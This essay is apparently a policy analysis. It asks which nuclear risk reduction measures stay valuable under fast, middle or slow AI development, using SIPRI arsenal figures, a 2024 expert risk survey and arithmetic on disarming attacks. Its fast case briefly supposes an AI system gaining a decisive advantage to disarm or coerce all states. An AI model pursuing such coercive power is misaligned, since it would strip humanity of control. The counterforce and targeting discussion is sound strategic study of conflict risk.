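# Which nuclear risk reduction measures keep their value however AI develops

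## The five measures and the ways a nuclear war could start

Nuclear risk reduction means steps that nuclear-armed states take, alone or by agreement, to make a nuclear war less likely or less destructive. Five recur in the debate: giving up launch under attack, de-alerting, declarations of no first use or sole purpose, crisis hotlines, and cuts in the number of warheads. Governments and analysts argued over most of them during the Cold War. They have a reason to reopen the argument because each measure rests on assumptions about what an opponent can see and hit in a crisis, and artificial intelligence could change both.

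So far AI seems to have changed nuclear forces only modestly. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that AI already contributes to many systems of nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and communications that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces). Because of secrecy, they can only assume that AI does support work there, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and is not used in targeting and launch decisions.

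### Deterrence, second strikes and crisis stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the expected punishment outweigh anything the attack could gain. With nuclear weapons, this works only if enough of them, and the means to order their use, would survive the opponent's best counterforce attack, which is an attack aimed at nuclear weapons and their command systems. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. States gain it by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them around on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, or owning more than an attacker could hit. A state that trusts its second strike has less to fear from a counterforce attack.

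Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos at known locations, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all its missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left, while the other state still has 50. If each missile carries three warheads, a state can target all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33. Each leader then knows that waiting could mean losing every missile, and that the other leader knows this too.

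Real forces are more complicated because the calculation leaves out submarines at sea. The United States has about 970 warheads on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles, one per missile. It stores another 400 warheads that fit those land-based missiles. SIPRI, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects both US and Russian deployments to rise, in Russia's case mainly because each missile would carry more warheads. Putting more warheads on each land-based missile would be less stable.

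### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate use

Accidental use happens without a leader's order, and could result from a technical fault or an officer who launches without authority. A crisis raises the danger because crews take warheads out of storage, mount them on missiles and move them, commanders loosen procedures so that forces can fire quickly, and everyone works long shifts. A missile launched by mistake cannot carry a warhead that is locked in a depot many kilometres away.

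Inadvertent use is the use of nuclear weapons by a leader who falsely believes their country is under attack. The order is genuine and the weapons work as designed, but the information is wrong, as it was in the false alarms of the Cold War. Some writers classify this as accidental use, which obscures the fact that better locks on the weapons would not prevent it. A crisis raises the risk of inadvertent use by making leaders expect an attack. Suppose an alarm is a thousand times more likely during a real attack than on an ordinary day. A leader who puts the chance of attack at one in a million should still think, after the alarm, that the chance is only about one in a thousand. A leader in the middle of a confrontation, who already puts it at one in a hundred, should move to about 90 per cent on the same alarm, even though the sensors are as reliable as before.

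Conventional fighting involving nuclear-armed states also produces ambiguous evidence. Russia has fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but the missile can also carry nuclear ones, and a country in its path could not be certain before impact which kind was coming. During their brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. SIPRI reports that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. That is somewhat reassuring, but one case of restraint is little evidence of how often restraint would hold. Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, warns that in authoritarian systems nobody can assume leaders will receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis.

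Deliberate use is a decision to use nuclear weapons based on accurate information. A leader might choose it to stave off defeat in a conventional war, to frighten an opponent into backing down, to destroy the opponent's weapons, or to retaliate. It becomes more likely when a nuclear-armed state is losing a war it regards as vital, or fears it is about to lose its nuclear forces. In its revised doctrine of November 2024, Russia appears to widen the circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and Korda suggest that the mixed performance of Russian conventional weapons in Ukraine could lead Russia to rely more on nuclear ones.

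The categories overlap in one case, when a leader strikes first because he expects an attack that nobody has yet launched. His forecast may be right or wrong, and poor crisis stability makes the strike look sensible either way.

### What each measure does

Launch under attack means launching on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land. "Launch on warning" often means the same thing. A state that gives it up commits to absorbing an attack before retaliating, so its leaders no longer have to decide within minutes whether to launch based on sensor data.

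De-alerting is any physical or procedural change that lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon, such as storing warheads apart from missiles. It differs from giving up launch under attack, which a state can do while leaving every missile ready to fire.

No-first-use promises and sole-purpose declarations do not change any hardware. Under a no-first-use policy, a state promises never to use nuclear weapons before an opponent does. In a sole-purpose declaration, a state says that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack or, if necessary, respond to it, but does not always rule out using them first.

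Crisis hotlines are secure links through which leaders or officers can ask an opponent what is happening and explain their own actions. They carry only information, so they help only if someone answers and the answer is credible.

Warhead reductions lower the number of nuclear weapons that a state holds or deploys, by treaty or by its own decision.

| Measure | Kind of use it mainly acts on | Main effect |
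|---|---|---|
| Giving up launch under attack | Inadvertent | Lowers the chance of war |
| De-alerting | Accidental and inadvertent | Lowers the chance of war |
| No first use or sole purpose | Deliberate | Lowers the chance of war |
| Crisis hotlines | Inadvertent, and deliberate use that grows out of misjudged intentions | Lowers the chance of war |
| Warhead reductions | All three | Limits the damage |

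The last column follows from how expected harm adds up. For each kind of use, multiply its probability by the damage it would do, then sum:

expected harm = (P accidental × D accidental) + (P inadvertent × D inadvertent) + (P deliberate × D deliberate)

Four of the five measures make nuclear war less likely. A hotline, for example, can stop a launch, but it doesn't limit the size of a launch that goes ahead. The fifth, reducing arsenals, mainly limits the damage a war would do. A faulty satellite will report the same false attack whether a state owns 500 warheads or 5,000, but a war started by that mistake would do far less damage if the state had 500.

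Reductions can also make war more or less likely. Removing extra warheads from silo-based missiles weakens the incentive to strike first, as in the example of the 100 missiles, but cuts so deep that an opponent could destroy the remaining weapons would strengthen it. There is also an old objection that leaders would fear a less destructive war less, making it more likely. Not every cut limits damage. The world total is still falling only because states are dismantling retired warheads, which takes away little or nothing that they could fire.

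### Arsenals and alert levels in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles, meaning available for use. About 4,012 of those were deployed, on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total | On high alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
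| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 | With the US, nearly all of the world's 2,100–2,200 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 | With Russia, nearly all of the world's 2,100–2,200 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 | Possibly a few at times |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 | A smaller number |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 | A smaller number |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 | Possibly a few at times |
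| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | – | 170 | None known |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | – | 90 | None known |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | – | 60 | None known |

The alert estimate is a worldwide range that covers only warheads on ballistic missiles. Each state's share can't exceed the number it has deployed on such missiles, which is about 1,370 for the United States and 1,596 for Russia. Something like two-thirds of those warheads must therefore be ready to launch at short notice. An earlier study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, which Kristensen introduced in *New Report*, had already counted some 1,800 US and Russian warheads able to launch within a few minutes. France and Britain kept some weapons on alert at lower readiness, and no other state had any on alert.

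China kept its warheads and missiles apart for decades, but Kristensen and Korda now think it may have placed a small number of warheads with operational forces, apparently to strengthen its second strike. They also cite US Defense Department assessments that China is building the satellites and radars it needs to launch before incoming missiles land. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) think that Pakistan still stores all its warheads away from its missiles. India does the same with nearly all of its warheads, except for a few that one submarine may occasionally carry.

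The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent, because largely the same people make both. The figures are best for the United States, which declassified its September 2023 stockpile total of 3,748 warheads. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, some 200 above SIPRI's estimate. Outside checks are getting scarcer, as Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021 and France in 2026.

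The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen steeply from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986, and Kristensen and colleagues place most of that fall in the 1990s. The usable stockpile has started to grow again, rising by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, although much of that increase came from a revised estimate of Russian forces rather than from new weapons.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

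No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave them seven years to meet those limits. The deployed figures above exceed 1,550 in part because analysts count the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. Verification had failed well before the treaty lapsed. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the caps.

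The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* that Washington wanted any new agreement to include China, and that China's disarmament ambassador refused, saying its forces were not on the same scale. The United States and Russia still carry out a range of risk reduction measures that they negotiated during the Cold War, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has far fewer with Russia and barely any with the United States.

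On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026), they set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit to a new treaty. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

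Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain repeated it together in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argues in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Shenzhen adds little to the 2022 statement. He points out that the five governments went further in 2022 by declaring a wish to work towards disarmament. A dialogue is not new either, since the same five have held one since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

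The 2022 text supports him on another point. In the full Russian version, TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, each government also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. That commitment directly concerns accidental use, and the Shenzhen declaration sets out no such steps.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis is more hopeful, treating the shared language as a possible political foundation for modest agreements, such as three-way notice of missile launches. Xi's statement before the meeting also left out China's usual condition that it will negotiate only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts, as *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes. But the omission is weak evidence of a change, and Russia's deputy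 foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that, as far as he understood, China's position had not changed.

Ryabkov also saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or among the three. On 26 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would continue the work but that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). The subject of the dialogue is also unsettled. In Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, Ryabkov insisted that nuclear risks cannot be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, and that new military technologies make a purely nuclear agenda too narrow.

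## How to value a measure when the course of AI is uncertain

The value of a measure that lowers the yearly risk of nuclear war depends on how long the measure lasts. A hotline that stays useful for thirty years lowers the total risk more than one that AI makes pointless in five. A treaty that governments need seven years to carry out does not lower the risk if AI upsets the balance between nuclear powers before then. Valuing any of the five measures therefore requires guessing the course of AI, and experts' guesses differ by decades.

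### Three cases

In the fast case, AI progress gives one state, or an AI system, a decisive advantage within a few years, meaning it could disarm or coerce all rivals without facing unacceptable retaliation. Measures that stabilize relations between rival nuclear powers would then lose most of their value, because the rivals could no longer deter the leader.

In the middle case, several states hold powerful AI, and none can reliably destroy another's second-strike capability. Leaders still deter one another, though they may have less time to decide and more reason to worry that their weapons would not survive. In the slow case, AI has little effect on nuclear forces for decades, and the measures work roughly as they would today.

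These labels describe AI's effect on nuclear forces, which may not follow the pace of AI research. Very capable AI could arrive in 2028 and still leave the world in the middle case, for example if several states built it at about the same time or if submarines stayed hard to find. The cases also don't cover every possibility. One state might pull ahead after fifteen years instead of three, and the measures would have been useful for fifteen years by then.

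Forecasts from 2026 differ widely on when general AI will arrive. On 26 July, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the median panellist put the chance of that at 80 per cent.

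Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, a six- to eightfold increase each year. Their estimate is a reason to take early dates seriously, but a large part of the dispute is whether that pace can continue.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel was forecasting AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. None of these forecasts gives a date for AI that can disarm a nuclear power, which would also depend on sensors, missiles and the opponent's response. The dates still affect planning. Someone who expects general AI in 2032 should ask whether a measure that takes seven years to put in place would take effect in time if chosen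 today, which is much less of a worry for someone who expects it in 2050.

### The formula

The benefit of a measure can be written as a sum over the three cases:

benefit = sum over cases of (probability of the case × yearly risk × share of risk removed × years in force) − any risk the measure adds

The probability of each case is a judgement, and the three must add up to 100 per cent. The yearly risk is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe in a given year if nobody adopts the measure. This risk can differ between cases, since a world in which leaders fear for their weapons may be more dangerous than today's.

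The share of risk removed is the fraction by which the measure lowers that yearly risk. It depends on which kind of use the measure acts on. If inadvertent use made up a fifth of all risk, a measure that halved the risk of inadvertent use would remove 10 per cent of the total.

A measure's years in force are the window (the years before AI makes the measure irrelevant) minus the lead time (the years between deciding on the measure and its taking effect). If the lead time is longer than the window, the measure has zero years in force. In the slow case, AI may never make the measure irrelevant, so the analyst has to pick a date at which to stop counting.

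The last term covers harm that the measure itself does. For instance, a promise of restraint might tempt an opponent to attack or lead a nervous ally to build its own nuclear weapons.

The result is how many percentage points a measure takes off the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The formula leaves out the catastrophe's severity. For measures that limit damage, above all warhead reductions, one has to replace yearly risk with yearly expected harm. Otherwise a warhead cut that saved a hundred million lives in a war, without making the war less likely, would score zero.

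### A worked example

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report that nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at a median of 5 per cent. That is roughly 0.25 per cent a year over about twenty years. Adding up yearly risks this small overstates the total only slightly. Over thirty years it gives 7.5 per cent, while the exact figure is 7.2 per cent.

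Suppose two measures would each cut the yearly risk by 25 per cent, or about 0.06 percentage points. One takes effect after one year and the other after seven, the time New START gave the United States and Russia to meet its limits. Suppose also that the window closes after 5 years in the fast case and 15 in the middle case, and that counting stops after 30 years in the slow case.

| Case | One-year measure: years in force | Points saved | Seven-year measure: years in force | Points saved |
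|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (5-year window) | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (15-year window) | 14 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Slow (30-year window) | 29 | 1.8 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Middle, with the yearly risk tripled | 14 | 2.6 | 8 | 1.5 |

The one-year measure always saves more because it is as strong as the seven-year measure and starts sooner. Its six extra years add about 0.38 points whenever the window outlasts both lead times. In the slow case, that is a modest gain over the 1.4 points the seven-year measure saves. In the fast case, the seven-year measure saves nothing, however strong it is.

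A slower measure can still be worth more if it removes more risk. The seven-year measure would have to remove about 44 per cent of the yearly risk in the middle case, or about 32 per cent in the slow case, to be worth as much as the one-year measure, which removes 25 per cent.

The last row assumes that the yearly risk in the middle case is higher than today's, perhaps because leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive an attack are quicker to fire them. Tripling the yearly risk triples what both measures save, so their ranking stays the same. At triple the risk, the seven-year measure saves slightly more over fifteen years than it would over thirty years at today's risk.

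If the fast, middle and slow cases have probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the one-year measure saves about 1.0 point at the ordinary yearly risk and the seven-year measure saves 0.7. Tripling the risk in the middle case raises these savings to 1.9 and 1.2 points, and raises that case's share of the one-year measure's value from about 40 per cent to about 70. If the probabilities are instead 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the savings at the ordinary yearly risk fall to 0.64 and 0.34 points. The disagreement about AI therefore changes how much any measure is worth, and a higher probability of fast development reduces the value of measures with long lead times proportionally more.

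The risk a measure adds matters most when the window is short. Suppose carrying out the one-year measure added a one-off risk of 0.3 points, for example because crews had to move weapons. The measure would then do slightly more harm than good in the fast case, but would still reduce overall risk by nearly 0.6 points in the middle case.

The case probabilities, the windows, the lead times, the one-off danger and the tripled risk are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. The 5 per cent and the 25 per cent have some evidence behind them, since 25 per cent was the experts' median estimate for the most effective of the policies that Williams and colleagues put to every participant. But the 5 per cent is an average over whatever futures the experts had in mind, presumably including some in which AI made things worse. If the middle case has a probability of 50 per cent and a yearly risk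 of 0.75 per cent, it alone adds 0.375 per cent a year to the average, which is more than the experts' 0.25 per cent for all futures together. Anyone who uses the tripled figure is therefore claiming that the median expert underestimated the risk.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The 5 per cent figure comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. It is the largest survey of nuclear specialists' views on the risk. Williams and colleagues first interviewed 14 people with long experience in nuclear policy to find questions that experts disagreed on and whose answers would change their estimates. They then recruited respondents by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. Respondents needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree.

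In spring 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed a questionnaire about events that might raise or lower the risk. That summer, 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters completed a second one about policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

Williams and colleagues defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 18.5 per cent or more. In a separate sample of 401 members of the public, the median was 10 per cent.

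It is hard to say whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about six months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to twenty years. The experts know the subject better, but some may overestimate the danger. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer, on the theory that people who understand their colleagues' views tend to forecast better. The median estimate of catastrophe was 25 per cent among the third of experts who guessed worst and 2 per cent among the third who guessed best. The theory has only limited support, so the difference is weak evidence that the highest estimates are too high.

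An earlier tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, shows the same pattern. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2050, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 1.83 per cent among 88 superforecasters and 3.4 per cent among 13 nuclear experts. Some participants started from a historical rate of zero nuclear catastrophes, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate tenfold. Participants also said they were unsure how transformative AI would affect nuclear risk.

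### Which events would change the forecasts

The first questionnaire asked how each participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2045 would change if a particular event happened by 2030. A deliberate nuclear attack would multiply the median expert's estimate by 4 and the median superforecaster's by 6.7. An inadvertent attack would triple both. An accidental detonation would leave both medians unchanged, though roughly 15 per cent of participants would lower their estimates because they thought the shock might frighten governments into acting.

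Conventional war would matter nearly as much. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would roughly triple both groups' estimates. The median expert gave it a 5 per cent chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster 1.8 per cent. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the estimates, but both groups thought it far more likely, with a median of 25 per cent among experts and 19 per cent among superforecasters.

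The median forecast stayed the same for two events that matter for AI and for the five measures: the United States adopting a no-first-use policy and missile submarines becoming easier to detect. Most participants thought a no-first-use policy would make no difference, and among the rest, more expected it to lower the risk than to raise it.

The result on submarines is some evidence against the tripled-risk assumption, because many states rely on hidden submarines for their second strike, and exposing them is one of the main ways AI could make the middle case more dangerous. But the question covered only whether, by 2030, a panel of experts would judge the Chinese, Russian or American submarine fleet "significantly less reliable" as a guarantee of retaliation than in 2024. A fleet can become less reliable and still be impossible to destroy in one attack. Participants also disagreed about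 whether detection would raise or lower the risk, so an unchanged median does not mean they all thought it harmless.

### What the experts thought policies would do

For the second questionnaire, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the effects of the policy itself and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments. This makes the answers much more useful for the formula. Hostile powers rarely sign treaties, so a treaty between them is good news partly because it is a sign that their relations have improved. The treaty did not cause that improvement, so it should not be counted as an effect of the treaty.

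All participants considered the same six general policies. Two were a secure communications network linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed state, and a failsafe review in which each government would look for ways its own weapons could go off by accident or be launched in error. Under another, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and would suspend high-risk uses. The other three would end the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, have all nuclear-armed states ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and establish a treaty to stop producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that weapons need.

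| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test-ban treaty ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of US president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
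| Fissile material treaty signed | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

All the figures are medians. For each policy, 94 to 96 experts and 37 superforecasters estimated the effect. The chances of adoption assume that governments decide within about three years of the survey.

The communications network ranked first in both groups. Its supporters often cited the Cuban missile crisis, when slow communication made misunderstanding more likely. Sceptics replied that some governments already ignore the hotlines they have, and that a network does nothing about the reasons states fight. Even among experts, a quarter thought the network would cut the risk by no more than 10 per cent, and another quarter thought it would cut it by about half or more.

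The experts' estimated risk reductions for the six measures add up to 94 per cent, but they expected the whole package to reduce risk by only 50 per cent. Medians need not add up exactly, but much of the gap is probably due to overlap. For example, a good hotline and a good failsafe review would both prevent some of the same false alarms from ending in war. Valuing measures one at a time and adding the results would therefore overstate the effect of a package.

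The gap between the two groups matters more than any gap between policies. In the middle case, with a lead time of one year, the network removes 25 per cent of a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent on the experts' figures, which lowers the risk by 0.88 percentage points over fourteen years. On the superforecasters' figures, it removes 15 per cent of a yearly risk of about 0.05 per cent, which lowers the risk by about 0.1 points. The network is therefore worth more than eight times as much on the experts' figures.

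The formula gives a measure's value once governments have adopted it. Someone deciding what to campaign for also needs to know how much a campaign would change the chance of adoption. Williams and colleagues asked experts what would happen if a nonprofit received $500 million to promote each policy. The median estimate of the chance of adoption rose from 15 to 30 per cent for failsafe reviews and from 15 to 25 per cent for the network. Multiplying each increase by the share of risk the policy would remove gives an expected reduction of about 3 per cent of all risk for the reviews and 2.5 per cent for the network. By this rough estimate the reviews are a slightly better use of money, but the participants ranked the network first for funding.

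### The five measures in the survey

The second questionnaire also covered 17 policies for particular rivalries, and several of these policies match measures discussed here. The samples for them are much smaller because each participant chose one rivalry and answered only on its policies, and those who chose Russia and NATO each saw only three of that rivalry's eight. Williams and colleagues use "launch on warning" for what is called launch under attack here.

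| Measure | Experts answering | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters answering | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Chance of adoption (experts / superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US no-first-use policy | 9 | 0% | 4 | 10% | 7.5% / 1% |
| US ends launch on warning | 16 | 20% | 11 | 3% | 5% / 2% |
| Russia ends launch on warning | 16 | 22% | 11 | 6% | 1% / 2% |
| Successor to New START | 25 | 20% | 11 | 5% | 20% / 17.5% |
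| India and Pakistan formalise low alert | 23 | 30% | 1 | 5% | 10% / 4% |

The sample sizes are for the question about risk; for some measures, a few more people answered the question about adoption. Because different people answered for different measures, the table cannot show that formal low alert in South Asia is better than a new US-Russian treaty. Williams and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

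The median estimate of zero effect for no first use deserves particular caution. Five of the nine experts thought the policy would make no difference and four thought it would lower the risk, so the median would have shown a reduction if one of the five had expected one too. But the first questionnaire also gave a median of no change, which makes the zero harder to dismiss.

Two of the 16 experts thought that a US decision to end launch on warning would raise the risk. The median expert gave it only a 5 per cent chance of adoption, rising to 17.5 per cent with the $500 million. By the same rough arithmetic, money spent on it would be as valuable as money spent on the communications network, though this estimate rests on the answers of 16 people. Superforecasters thought that the money would make no difference.

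The South Asian result is surprising because India and Pakistan already keep nearly all their warheads away from their missiles. The policy would formalise this practice in an agreement requiring both states to keep their land-based weapons unassembled. Perhaps the experts expected the practice to erode without an agreement. The experts on US-Chinese relations preferred dialogue to declarations. Their median estimates were that regular high-level dialogue between the two governments would cut risk by 25 per cent and had a 45 per cent chance of adoption.

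Scholars have since turned the survey into an article. The abstract in *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar notice from Harvard's Belfer Center, repeats the medians of 5 and 1 per cent and again identifies a multilateral crisis communication system as the most promising policy. It describes a no-first-use policy and an end to the president's sole launch authority as relatively less important. The article uses the same data as the survey, so it adds no independent support.

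### How far to trust the numbers

The sample leaves out many of the people whose views matter most. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15 per cent in Pakistan, while very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Williams and colleagues offered the questionnaires only in English, and most experts worked at universities and think tanks, not in governments or armed forces. The list of policies also leaned towards restraint, with few options for experts who believe that larger arsenals would make war less likely.

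Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the cost-effectiveness of policies. Their threshold of 10 million deaths puts regional and global wars in the same category, although the rare, enormous wars probably account for much of the harm that a good policy could prevent. The worked example above has the same problem, so it can be used to compare the effects of lead time and window length, but not to decide how much a government should spend.

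The survey is also more than two years old, and participants judged a successor to New START while the treaty was still in force. Now that it has lapsed, a successor might remove more risk than they estimated. Adoption also looks less likely, because the 20 per cent estimate was based on a decision by about 2027 and Russian officials do not expect formal talks soon.

The participants also answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed. Some worried in 2024 that new military technologies would raise the risk, and the median expert thought a joint assessment of AI in nuclear command and control would cut it by a fifth. But Williams and colleagues did not ask how the other measures would perform in a world where several states hold powerful AI. For the middle case, we have to look at how each measure works to estimate the share of risk it removes.

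## Whether AI can find and destroy nuclear forces

The value of all five measures depends on whether nuclear forces would survive an attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate can accept the risks of waiting out an alarm, storing warheads apart from missiles, promising not to fire first and owning fewer weapons. If it fears losing its forces, it has a reason to refuse all of these. The fast case also differs from the other two in whether forces would survive.

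In a November 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study the subject at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy the weapons, disable the command systems, or shoot down any missiles the victim still launches. A serious attempt would probably combine all three.

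### The arithmetic of a disarming attack

Suppose a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, 5 survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives is 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a probability of about 99.9 per cent against each one.

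Independence means that knowing whether one launcher survives does not change the odds for any other. That is a fair assumption if warheads miss by random distances, but not if a single cyberattack or new sensor affects every launcher at once. Suppose the whole attack relies on one method that has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and otherwise destroys none. The average number of survivors is still 5, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. The attacker also now runs a 5 per cent risk of facing all 100 launchers.

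Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. A decoy that fools an image-recognition system in one forest will probably fool it in every forest. Shared weaknesses are also a reason for states to own several kinds of nuclear force. If an attacker needs separate breakthroughs against silos, trucks and submarines, and each independently has an even chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 12.5 per cent.

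### Silos

States protect silos with reinforced concrete and steel but do not hide their locations. AI therefore adds nothing to finding them, and the danger comes from more accurate weapons. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better guidance and sensors were undermining states' ability to protect their arsenals. A summary of their article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one warhead from a US submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent now.

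Land-based missiles have improved as well. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 symposium paper, calculates that two US Minuteman warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about 96 per cent today. He adds that attackers once had to stop at two warheads per silo because the explosions could destroy other arriving warheads, and that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If two warheads have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, each has about an 80 per cent chance, and adding a third raises the combined chance to 99.2 per cent. Using three warheads per silo instead of two would then raise the chance of destroying all of 100 silos from 1.7 to 45 per cent.

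Sending three warheads at each of the 400 silos that hold US missiles would take 1,200 warheads, about three-quarters of the number on Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. Russia's missiles would also need to be as accurate as American ones.

Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use one-eighth of the power. Press estimates that US missiles now need only one sixty-fourth of the power they needed in 1985 to do the same job. That reduction looks too large, because his miss distances of 183 metres then and about 60 metres now imply roughly one twenty-eighth. Either reduction matters politically. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that small warheads could cut the deaths from an attack on nuclear forces from millions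 to tens of thousands, which leaders might find easier to accept.

The main remaining protection for missiles in silos is launch under attack. Pimpale expects attackers to shorten the time available to launch by firing missiles from submarines on low trajectories. These missiles could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. Crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but sensors have improved greatly since then.

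AI helps states search for nuclear forces by going through data that people don't have time to examine. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects satellite images and intercepted signals faster than its analysts can process them. A state could train software on photographs from Beijing's military parades to recognise the trucks that carry China's missiles.

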